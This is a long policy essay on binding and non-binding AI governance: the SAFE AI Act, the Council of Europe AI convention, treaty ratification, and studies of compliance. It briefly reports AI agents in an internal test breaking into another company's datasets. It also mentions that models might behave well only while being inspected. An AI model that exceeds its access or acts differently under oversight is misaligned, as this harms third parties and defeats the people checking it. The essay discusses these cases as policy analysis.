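- **SAFE AI Act:** This discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

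The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering what happened at Hugging Face. Under that rule, a victim could rely on the attack itself, without proving that OpenAI broke a promise about its sandboxes.

California may act sooner. Hashim and colleagues describe a November report, commissioned by Newsom, that calls for giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said that in January he will start working with the legislature on the report's recommendations.

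## What changes when states require a binding agreement

A law passed in California or Washington can bind developers, but other governments can't insist that it stay in force. Governments that want a legally binding commitment from each other have to make a treaty. A treaty takes much longer to make than a declaration, and much of the work comes after it is signed.

The only treaty on AI in general is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union.

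### From draft to duty

The Council of Europe set up a committee in 2019 to study whether an AI treaty was feasible, and a second committee later drafted one. Eleven non-member states joined the negotiations, including the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Ministers adopted the text in May 2024.

Whoever signs a treaty needs authority to act for the state. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have it because of their office, while other officials normally need a document called full powers. The United States, Britain and the European Union all signed the Convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Convention also requires ratification, in which a state formally consents to be bound, so signing alone did not commit them to carry it out.

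Most governments need some approval at home before they ratify a treaty. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent. Presidents often avoid this by making executive agreements, which rest on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own powers. These agreements bind the country internationally just as a treaty does. In the early 1970s Congress worried that presidents were bypassing the Senate, sometimes without telling Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that the resulting Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of these agreements.

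Fifty years later Congress extended the act to some non-binding texts. According to *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, the State Department must now report such a text if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or if a senior member of the foreign affairs committees asks for it in writing. The amendments took effect in September 2023, less than two months before the Bletchley summit. Congress evidently thought some non-binding texts were important enough to monitor, though reporting a declaration does not make it binding.

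A British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Parliament does not have to vote. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the government must explain why it still wants to ratify and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can in principle delay ratification indefinitely by repeating the vote. The House of Lords can only make the government give an explanation. Ratification does not change British law, so the government may also need new legislation to carry out what it promised.

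The European Parliament consented to the Convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The member states' governments then approved it on 21 April 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May.

A treaty usually sets its own threshold for entering into force. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three of the Council's member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories (20 states and the EU), of which only the EU had ratified. If four more signatories ratified in December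 2026, three of them member states, the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Until the Convention is in force, the EU has no duty to carry it out, despite having ratified it.

States can sometimes ratify a treaty with a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision for them alone. The Convention allows only one kind, for federal states whose central government can't legislate on everything the text covers. But any party can withdraw at any time with a little over three months' notice, so a new government could leave within half a year.

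### What the Convention requires

Most of the duties in the text published by the Council of Europe (2024) begin with the words "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures". The word "maintain" lets a state rely on laws it already has. Among other things, each party must:

- identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law
- require testing before a system's first use, "where appropriate"
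- consider whether to ban uses that it thinks are incompatible with human rights
- let people affected by an AI system complain to an authority, and give them enough information to contest its decisions
- set up independent oversight
- report to the other parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that

Parties must apply the Convention to their own public authorities and to contractors acting for them. For other companies, they can either apply the Convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks, and each party must declare which it will do. Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act.

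No treaty of this kind binds companies directly, so its effect on them depends on what each state does at home. A state may not need a new law to comply. According to the explanatory report, "other appropriate measures" can include voluntary ones, although the duty to address the risks is itself binding. A government could therefore try to meet its treaty obligation by encouraging companies to make non-binding pledges. If the United States ratified the Convention, it might well cite the White House Accord.

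The Convention has wide exclusions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law. The Convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

This last exclusion matters a lot for frontier models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a government could argue that the Convention did not cover them. Its critics could answer that agents able to get into other people's datasets clearly had the potential to interfere with privacy. The critics would probably have the better argument, but only because the test went wrong. It is less clear whether the Convention would have required any precautions beforehand.

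Compared with the safety declarations, the Convention asks more of governments and less of frontier developers.

| | Paris Declaration, 2026 | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Frontier models, including misuse and loss of control | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Most specific promise | Companies will build shutdown mechanisms | Governments will provide oversight and a way to complain |
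| Models in training or internal use | Covered by the shutdown promise | Mostly excluded |
| Check on governments | None | Periodic reports to the other parties |
| Legal duty | Very probably none | Yes, once in force |

The amount of change the Convention requires varies by country. It requires little of the EU, which had already passed the AI Act. According to its explanatory report, no provision is meant to create new human rights obligations. A state with no independent oversight of AI would have more to do. The Bletchley Declaration requires less than the Convention or the AI Act, since a government could sign it and do nothing new.

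The drafters borrowed from non-binding texts. They took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, and the explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration as one of three political declarations that inspired the negotiations. Bletchley probably had little influence, because the negotiators had already produced most of their drafts when it was issued in November 2023. The OECD definition is a better example of a non-binding text gaining legal force through other law, although it won't have that force until the Convention takes effect.

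### What follows a breach

If the Convention is in force and a party never sets up its oversight body, the general rules on breach apply. These are in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Law Commission wrote. The state must end the breach, repair the damage and still do what it promised. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law.

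An injured state can also take countermeasures, but only to get the offender to comply, not to punish it. They must be temporary, proportionate to the injury and as easy to reverse as possible. They can't involve force or suspend basic human rights, so a state couldn't respond to a breach of this Convention by stripping its own residents of the same protections.

It is also hard to identify the injured state. If a country has no oversight body, its own people are the most likely to suffer. Other parties could demand that it comply, because it made the promise to all of them, but lawyers disagree about whether states that have suffered no injury can take countermeasures. The injured state is easier to identify if a poorly supervised model in one country shuts down hospitals in another. Even then, a state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, so the injured state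 would have to show that the other state had failed in its own duty to supervise the company.

A court can decide such a dispute only if the states have agreed to let it. Under Article 29 of the Convention, parties "shall seek a settlement" by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and no court has automatic jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a treaty that included them would need a clause giving a court jurisdiction, which both would have to accept.

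In practice, a government that broke the Convention would mostly face criticism at meetings, as it would for ignoring a declaration, but its critics could demand compliance as a legal right.

### What the Convention lost on the way

The fifth prediction is that making a text binding reduces participation or ambition. The best evidence about ambition is Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which compares the Convention's published drafts.

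In 2020 the first committee considered both an ordinary convention, with fairly concrete obligations, and a framework convention, which would set out broad principles and leave states considerable discretion. The committee thought that detailed duties might be premature, that rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and that states would be more willing to be bound by a framework. The treaty's planners therefore chose to give up some detail in the hope of gaining participation.

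The draft of June 2022 would have regulated private companies directly and given people specific rights, such as the right to see relevant records, have a human review a decision and know when they were dealing with an AI system. In July 2023, the negotiators removed the direct regulation of companies and most of these rights. Under the final text, parties need only "seek to ensure" that people are told they are interacting with AI. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally.

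Civil society groups blamed the weaker safeguards on the involvement of countries such as the United States. They may be right, but outsiders can't check because the governments' negotiating positions are confidential. Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 drafts, and governments may have become more reluctant to restrict an industry that now looked more valuable. Stoyanova argues that general wording does not necessarily make the duties weaker, because human rights law can supply some of the missing content.

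The evidence about participation is mixed. The EU signed as a bloc, so none of its 27 members has signed separately. Of the 30 other states that could sign, 20 have, which is a respectable turnout for a binding text. But signing commits a state to little, and no state has ratified. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime had the same threshold of five ratifications and had received four by the same age.

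American conduct fits the prediction badly. The United States signed the binding Convention in September 2024 and refused to sign the non-binding Paris statement five months later. The change of president in between seems to have mattered more than the legal status of either text. But the Biden administration never asked the Senate to approve the Convention, so its signature is only weak evidence that it would have accepted the duties.

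Making the Convention binding slowed it down. Governments agreed on the Bletchley Declaration at one summit. The Convention took five years from the first committee to signature, and more than two years after signature it is still not in force. For a treaty about frontier models, a similar delay could be more harmful than weak wording, because the models it was written for would be long out of date.

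### Where governments stand

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He promised to encourage the technology instead of holding it back, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A week later he signed the voluntary accord with six American companies. He therefore seems willing to accept some safety commitments, as long as foreign governments have no say in them.

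Even a president who wanted a treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate if every senator voted. An executive agreement would avoid that vote but need another legal basis, and a later president could probably withdraw from it unilaterally.

China supports international institutions for AI, at least in public. In 2023 it backed UN discussions about creating one, and in 2025 its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The Center on International Cooperation writes that China and the United States took opposite positions when the Security Council discussed frontier AI in September 2026. But China gives up little by supporting an institution while the United States refuses to join. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much better evidence that China would accept binding limits, and it does not appear to have made one.

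Several other governments want an international body. The leaders who signed the Call for Control asked UN members to explore creating one. President Lula of Brazil said that failing to regulate AI and large technology companies would be an "unforgivable historical omission." President Macron called for more capacity to audit models, but also said France intends to take part in the race to build them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a shared risk management framework with independent oversight.

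An international body does not have to bind anyone. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN's existing scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Both can inform governments but cannot give them orders.

Some campaigners would rather not wait for a treaty. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the UN speeches, urges every country to license AI developers, make them liable for harm and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Countries can do all of this under their own laws. If enough countries with large markets did so, American and Chinese companies would have to meet the requirements to sell there, even if their governments never joined a treaty.

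### An illustration with invented numbers

Is a strong treaty without the United States and China better than a weak pledge that includes them? A simple formula helps to show what the answer depends on:

result = share of frontier AI covered × depth × rate of compliance

Share and compliance run from 0 to 1, and depth from 0 to 10. The numbers below are made up for illustration. In this example, the two leading states have 90% of frontier AI, and states accept a slightly less demanding text when it is binding but comply with it twice as often as with a nonbinding one.

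| Agreement | Share | Depth | Compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge that everyone joins | 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Treaty without the two leading states | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Treaty with them | 1 | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |

The treaty is the best of the three if the leading states join and the worst if they don't. Without them, even perfect compliance would raise its result only to 0.8. With them, the treaty beats the pledge if the compliance rate is above 0.5, because 8 × compliance is then more than 4.

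The same formula shows how much negotiators could concede to bring the leading states in. At 80% compliance, they could cut the treaty's depth from 8 to 5 before it became no more effective than the pledge. At the original depth and the same compliance, the treaty would have to cover more than 62.5% of frontier AI to outperform the pledge. If each leading state had 45%, getting only one of them to join would not be enough.

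The formula treats the three factors as independent, although a deeper agreement is usually harder to keep. It also counts all compliance equally. If the 40% who keep the pledge would have acted that way anyway, the pledge's effect is close to zero, and the treaty would look much better by comparison.

Multiplying by the share covered assumes that covering half of frontier AI prevents half of the harm. That is a reasonable guess for some harms, such as fraud, but a bad one for a catastrophe that a single uncontrolled model could cause, because leaving out one major developer might defeat the treaty's purpose. Developers might also move to countries outside the treaty.

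A treaty among smaller states could still influence outsiders through those states' markets, or set up an inspection system that the leading states could join later. Governments can also keep a broad pledge while a smaller group negotiates a treaty. The formula leaves out time, which favours the pledge at first but could later favour the treaty if the treaty lasts longer.

### Treaty proposals and the problem of checking

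Proposals for a binding agreement differ mainly in what they would limit. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines", things that AI systems must never do or that people must never use them for. With less than a month left, governments have not reached one.

Another approach is to limit computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ operations. That is a hundredth of the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report. Other proposals would create an AI inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material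 to weapons.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons have gone on longer, and Hickok and colleagues report that a UN expert group is still working towards a binding ban on weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. Such a treaty would mainly restrict armies, which states control directly, so it would depend less on regulating companies.

A treaty on frontier AI would need a way to detect cheating. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so an agency could try to keep count of them. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder, since the same ones can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Developers could keep tamper-proof records of each training run, so that inspectors could repeat small parts of it and compare the results. Red lines on model behaviour are even harder to check, because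 a model might behave well only while inspectors are testing it.

Inspections may deter states more than legal duties do. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, so they left those tests out of their treaty and banned only the kinds they could detect from a distance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding and bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspection system, and nearly 190 states have joined. When negotiators tried to add one in 2001, the United States rejected the draft, partly because inspectors might expose the secrets of its biotechnology companies.

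These cases suggest that the fifth prediction overstates the importance of legal form. States have accepted a broad binding ban when nobody would check on them, and have narrowed or rejected agreements because of inspections. An AI treaty with serious inspections would probably meet the same resistance, since the weights of a frontier model are extremely valuable and a thief could copy them in full.

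## Whether binding agreements are kept better than non-binding ones

People who call for an AI treaty usually assume that governments keep legal duties better than political promises. If they are wrong, a treaty could take years to negotiate and achieve little more than a declaration. An ideal test would make the same promise binding for a random half of governments and see which half kept it better. Nobody can do this, so researchers mostly have to study treaties that governments chose to join.

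### What studies of treaties have found

A team led by Steven Hoffman, who works on global health and law at York University in Canada, published the largest review of the evidence in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, and pooled the results of the 82 stronger ones.

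Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Studies even linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since they face few consequences for not complying.

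The title of their summary is stronger than the evidence. Failing to measure an effect doesn't show that there was none, and researchers have studied only a tiny share of the world's roughly 250,000 treaties. The review also can't show whether binding texts work better than non-binding ones, because it covers only treaties, which are binding.

Its findings on treaty design are more useful for AI. Outside trade and finance, the team looked at complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body). Only enforcement was associated with better results. This is discouraging for an AI treaty whose only check is periodic reports, like the Framework Convention. But governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, in which case the better results would reflect the governments' intentions rather than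 the sanctions.

Trade may be different because governments can withdraw their own concessions when another country breaks the rules. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade rules, under which countries exchange concessions, with human rights treaties, under which no government gains much from another's compliance. AI safety seems to fall between the two. A government that lets its developers neglect safety may endanger other countries, but those countries have no matching concession to withdraw and would have to restrict something else, such as chip exports or access to their markets.

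The timing of the effects is also a problem for the legal explanation. A treaty's duties normally begin only when it enters into force, but studies found the largest effects when they measured from signing, much smaller ones from ratification, and none from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may change what governments regard as normal. Alternatively, governments may sign treaties when they are already changing their behavior.

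### Two estimates for one IMF rule

The best-known dispute about this second possibility concerns the International Monetary Fund. Article VIII of its founding treaty commits members to letting people obtain foreign currency for ordinary payments such as imports and interest. Members can put off accepting this duty, but they can't formally withdraw once they have accepted it.

*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) argued that accepting Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement changes what governments do. The Fund publishes data on restrictions but rarely punishes anyone, so Simmons expected the pressure to come from investors and traders, who can take their business elsewhere. In the raw data, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, and countries that had not accepted it did so in 76%. After controls for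 economic conditions, the difference was as large as 27 percentage points.

Using the same data, on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that much of the change came before countries accepted the article. In roughly the last four years before acceptance, the share of these countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The Fund encouraged this pattern, because it usually waited until countries had removed most of their restrictions before urging them to accept. Since countries chose whether to accept, differences between those that did and the rest may partly reflect which countries chose to accept, rather than the effect of accepting.

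Simmons had controlled for factors such as economic growth, but nobody can directly measure a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein built a model to allow for such hidden factors. One equation estimated which countries would accept the article. Two others estimated which countries would restrict payments, one for those that had accepted it and one for those that hadn't. The model let the unexplained parts of acceptance and restriction be correlated.

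Among countries that had accepted the article, the correlation was −0.53, so countries with an unmeasured reason to accept it also tended to have one to avoid restrictions. After allowing for this, von Stein estimated that acceptance reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select countries that intend to comply and hold them to that intention. A government may sign in good faith and later want to back out during a crisis. They also showed that much of the gap between the two estimates came from technical choices, such as how to account for the passage of time, and argued that von Stein's method was statistically unsound.

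They paired countries that accepted the article with similar countries that did not, matching them partly on their record of restrictions over the previous four years. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 countries they could follow through the whole period. A year after acceptance, the accepting countries were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

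Matching can't rule out unmeasured differences in political will, which were von Stein's main concern. The interval is also wide enough to include von Stein's 13 points, although the two figures measure slightly different things. The legal commitment probably had some effect of its own for a year or two, but a much smaller one than the raw data suggest.

Even this dispute doesn't compare legal promises with political ones. Simmons thinks Article VIII makes it harder for states to back out because it sets a clear standard, brings regular consultations with the Fund's staff and gives outsiders a reason to apply pressure. A non-binding text could provide the standard and the consultations just as well.

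In later work on the same article, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren found that compliance also depends on whether a country's executive has shifted to the left or right. Such shifts are therefore a problem for binding commitments too.

### Good records on easy promises

A treaty can also have a good compliance record because it requires little. Downs and colleagues looked for such cases among American arms control agreements since 1945. Both superpowers kept to the limits in the SALT II treaty for several years without a legal duty to do so, but this is less impressive given that the treaty allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

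Researchers have pointed out that most of the early cuts in emissions under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, came before governments had ratified it. Governments later made the protocol far more demanding, but it also restricts trade with non-members, which fits the argument that more demanding promises need stronger enforcement.

Trade rules developed in the same direction. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members authorised retaliation only once. When they agreed on more demanding rules in the 1990s, they created the World Trade Organization and made authorisation automatic unless every member objected.

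The treaties that cut American and Soviet nuclear weapons from 1987 onwards are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because they were deep agreements without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so it is difficult to say what it would have done without the treaties. This is a fair point about the later cuts, but it applies less well to the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the two countries signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up, and which included unusually intrusive inspections.

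### Experiments on public support

Experiments can avoid the selection problem, because the researcher decides who hears about which promise. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) asked 2,230 American adults to imagine a future government deciding on climate policy. Some read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut emissions by 25% within ten years. Others read that it had refused to join. All participants read that countries face no legal or economic penalties for breaking their promises.

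When people chose between doing nothing and cutting emissions by 25% at a cost of $32 a month per household, 64% supported the cut without a pledge and 78% supported it with one. Support rose among Republicans, Democrats and independents. But an overambitious pledge could reduce support for useful policies that fell short of it.

The experiment shows that a promise without penalties can affect public opinion. But the 14-point difference may overstate the effect, because one group read about a government that openly refused to promise anything, while the other was reminded that doing nothing would break a promise. No participants read about a legally enforceable target. A better test of legal form would give everyone the same promise and vary only whether it was binding.

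Comparing how long agreements last doesn't settle the question either. Julian Nyarko found that American treaties with Senate approval last longer than executive agreements, and concluded that the treaties signal a firmer commitment. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, disputed this because governments may deliberately make a serious agreement short-term. Treaties and executive agreements are both binding under international law, so the comparison is about the Senate's role.

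### Legal form and monitoring in practice

Individual cases can help separate the effect of legal form from the effect of monitoring, because some non-binding promises are easy to check and some treaties are almost impossible to check.

| | Others could check fairly well | Others could check very little |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | 1963 test ban: states mostly complied<br>Paris climate reporting: many governments late | Biological Weapons Convention: the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
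| Not binding | Basel banking accords: wide adoption<br>Nuclear test moratorium: held for almost three years<br>Paris climate targets: mixed record<br>Helsinki Final Act: frequent breaches, but lasting influence | World Health Organization (WHO) code on recruiting health workers: little change in policy |

The Basel accords set out how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. They come from the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors with no legal authority over any country. In 1988 its members, then from twelve countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted the standard.

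Much of the standard's force came from outside the agreement. National regulators turned it into binding domestic rules, as the prediction about borrowed force suggests. The United States and Britain had also agreed on their own common standard in 1987 and raised the possibility of applying it to foreign banks, which gave Japan a strong reason to join. Governments have complied less when the rules were expensive for their own banks. In 2014 the Committee's reviewers rated the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", and the United States missed the January 2023 start date for a later set of reforms.

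In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. None of them had a legal duty to stop, and President Eisenhower said the United States would be free to resume from January 1960. The Soviet Union had promised not to test unless a Western power did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. The United States followed within about two weeks.

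During the moratorium, large explosions were easy to detect from abroad, so each side could be fairly confident that the others were not conducting them. Small explosions were harder to detect, and American scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran about 35 experiments with nuclear yields of less than a pound of TNT.

The 1963 test ban can be compared unusually closely with the voluntary moratorium that preceded it, because the same three governments made both commitments, which covered nearly the same conduct. The binding treaty has lasted for more than sixty years, but it also required less, since it allowed underground tests. The United States alone carried out hundreds of them afterwards. Relations had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis, so it is impossible to say how much the legal duty contributed to the treaty's survival.

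The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how little a legal duty can do by itself. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the 1972 convention banning these weapons and was one of the three governments that held its official copies. At about the same time, it began expanding its programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments learned much more after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

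The Paris climate agreement combines binding and non-binding commitments. Each party must submit a new emissions target every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to meet the target. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* calls its provisions on non-compliance "very weak". In the last hours of the 2015 negotiations, American officials noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" lead with economy-wide targets, where they had expected "should". The organisers changed the word, treating "shall" as a mistake, which let the Obama administration join without asking the Senate for approval.

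Only 13 of the Paris Agreement's 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for their binding duty to submit new targets, though more than a hundred had submitted them by the end of the year. Their record on meeting the targets, which are not binding, is also mixed. Projected warming has fallen since 2015, but solar panels have also become much cheaper, so it's hard to say how much of the drop is due to the agreement.

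The Helsinki Final Act worked mainly through citizens. Soviet newspapers printed its full text in 1975, and the following year the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to document breaches of its human rights promises. The authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and forced the group to close in 1982. By then activists in several countries had formed similar groups, including one in New York that later became Human Rights Watch. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued that this movement helped bring down the communist governments of Eastern Europe. Economic failure and Gorbachev's reforms probably mattered more.

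The effect of Helsinki's legal status is also hard to isolate. The Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 quoted the non-binding Final Act, but they also quoted two binding UN human rights treaties that their government had ratified. They seem to have used whatever official promises were available.

The WHO's non-binding code of 2010 asks rich countries not to recruit health workers too aggressively from poor ones. Four years later, most people interviewed in four high-income countries for *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* saw no significant change in policy as a direct result of the code. Governments report on their own compliance, and *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that experts routinely question the reliability of self-reporting under other WHO rules. A binding version might have failed too, since hospitals short of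 nurses would have had the same reason to recruit them from poor countries.

These cases suggest that monitoring matters more than legal form, but Hoffman's team found no benefit from transparency or oversight alone. The most likely explanation is that monitoring helps mainly when someone is prepared to respond. Downs and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a binding agreement that limited warships. Several countries built ships over the limits, and American officials knew or suspected that Japan was cheating, but domestic politics discouraged a strong response. During the test moratorium, by contrast, each government knew that its rivals would quickly resume testing if it did.

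### How well these cases fit AI

| Case | Who had to cooperate | Could outsiders see a breach? | Pace of change | Whose conduct had to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | Twelve countries at first | Supervisors could inspect banks | Slow | Private banks |
| Test moratorium | Three countries | Yes, for large explosions | Moderate | Governments |
| Biological weapons | Nearly all countries | Rarely | Moderate | Mostly governments |
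| Paris climate agreement | Nearly all countries | Yes, from emissions data | Slow | Governments, companies and households |
| Helsinki | 35 countries | Yes, especially the victims | Slow | Governments |
| Frontier AI | A few countries with leading developers | Releases yes, internal work rarely | Very fast | Mostly private companies |

Basel is probably the closest match. A few countries are home to nearly all frontier AI developers, as a few were home to most large international banks, and in both cases private companies have to make most of the changes. But a bank supervisor can demand to see a bank's records and take away its licence. The Basel Committee also took until 2004 to replace its 1988 standard, and an AI standard left in place for 16 years would be badly out of date.

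The nuclear test moratorium suggests that a few rivals can hold back for a while without a treaty if each can see what the others are doing. This is encouraging for an agreement on public releases. It is much less relevant to a pause in training, because a training run, unlike a nuclear test, doesn't produce seismic waves that other countries can detect.

Work inside an AI company is more like work in a biological laboratory, where outsiders may not know about a dangerous experiment until something escapes, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026. But a company has customers and competitors, and its employees can resign and talk to journalists, whereas Pasechnik had to defect. A secret government AI programme would be a much closer parallel to Pasechnik's case.

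The Paris climate agreement resembles the Seoul commitments in that participants set their own targets. But AI companies' danger thresholds are harder to compare than emissions because they have no common unit like tonnes of carbon dioxide. Countries also had decades to set up ways of measuring emissions.

The Helsinki case suggests that people may use a declaration in ways its signatories never expected. Employees and campaigners can already quote AI companies' promises back to them, usually at far less risk than Orlov took. But the Helsinki groups took many years to gain much influence, and a dangerous model could cause harm much sooner than that.

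### The case for informal agreements

In 1991 the political scientist Charles Lipson explained why governments often prefer informal agreements, even on important subjects. Governments can conclude such agreements quickly, keep them private, change them easily and avoid ratification. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev reached a deal through letters and private assurances, including a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. A treaty would have taken too long, and seeking Senate approval would have made it hard to keep the promise secret.

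Raustiala adds that governments may weaken an agreement's monitoring as well as its promises in exchange for making it binding. Bodansky, in *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter*, calls binding form a potential "double-edged sword" for similar reasons, and thinks transparency, accountability and precision can also make a significant difference.

Guzman and Meyer argue that when a state breaks a legal duty, it loses reputation that other states don't gain. Suppose one country gains 3 points from a breach, another loses 2, and the first also loses 2 in reputation. Together they lose 1 point, but without the loss of reputation they would gain 1. If the penalty isn't large enough to prevent the breach, it only makes them worse off overall. States that expect some breaches may therefore sensibly choose a non-binding agreement.

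This argument is much weaker when a breach does serious harm. If the second country lost 200 points, even a small chance that a legal duty would prevent the breach could justify the penalty. Guzman and Meyer's reasoning may suit an agreement on the format of safety reports, but it is a poor guide to an agreement on AI models that could help make biological weapons.

Informal agreements are also easier to leave. The Soviet Union gave two days' notice before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, while the 1963 test ban treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. Bypassing parliament may speed up an agreement, but then fewer people at home have agreed to defend it. A binding agreement can also open up other means of enforcement. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, in *How Activists Perceive the Utility of International Law*, mention lawsuits in national and international courts, and trade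 agreements that withdraw benefits from countries that break binding standards.

The best argument for non-binding agreements on AI is that they are faster. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a paper on the WHO's tobacco treaty, warns that treaty negotiations are costly, may fail and bring benefits only after a long delay. But it describes how governments can agree on a general treaty first and add detailed protocols later, as they did on illicit tobacco. An AI treaty could similarly set out the duties to test models and admit inspectors, and leave the technical thresholds to a committee that updates them every few months.

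A few countries could also agree informally on a standard and then each make it binding at home, as governments did with the Basel banking standards. That would depend on regulators with the power to inspect developers and stop a release, and Congress has not yet given any American agency that power over frontier AI.
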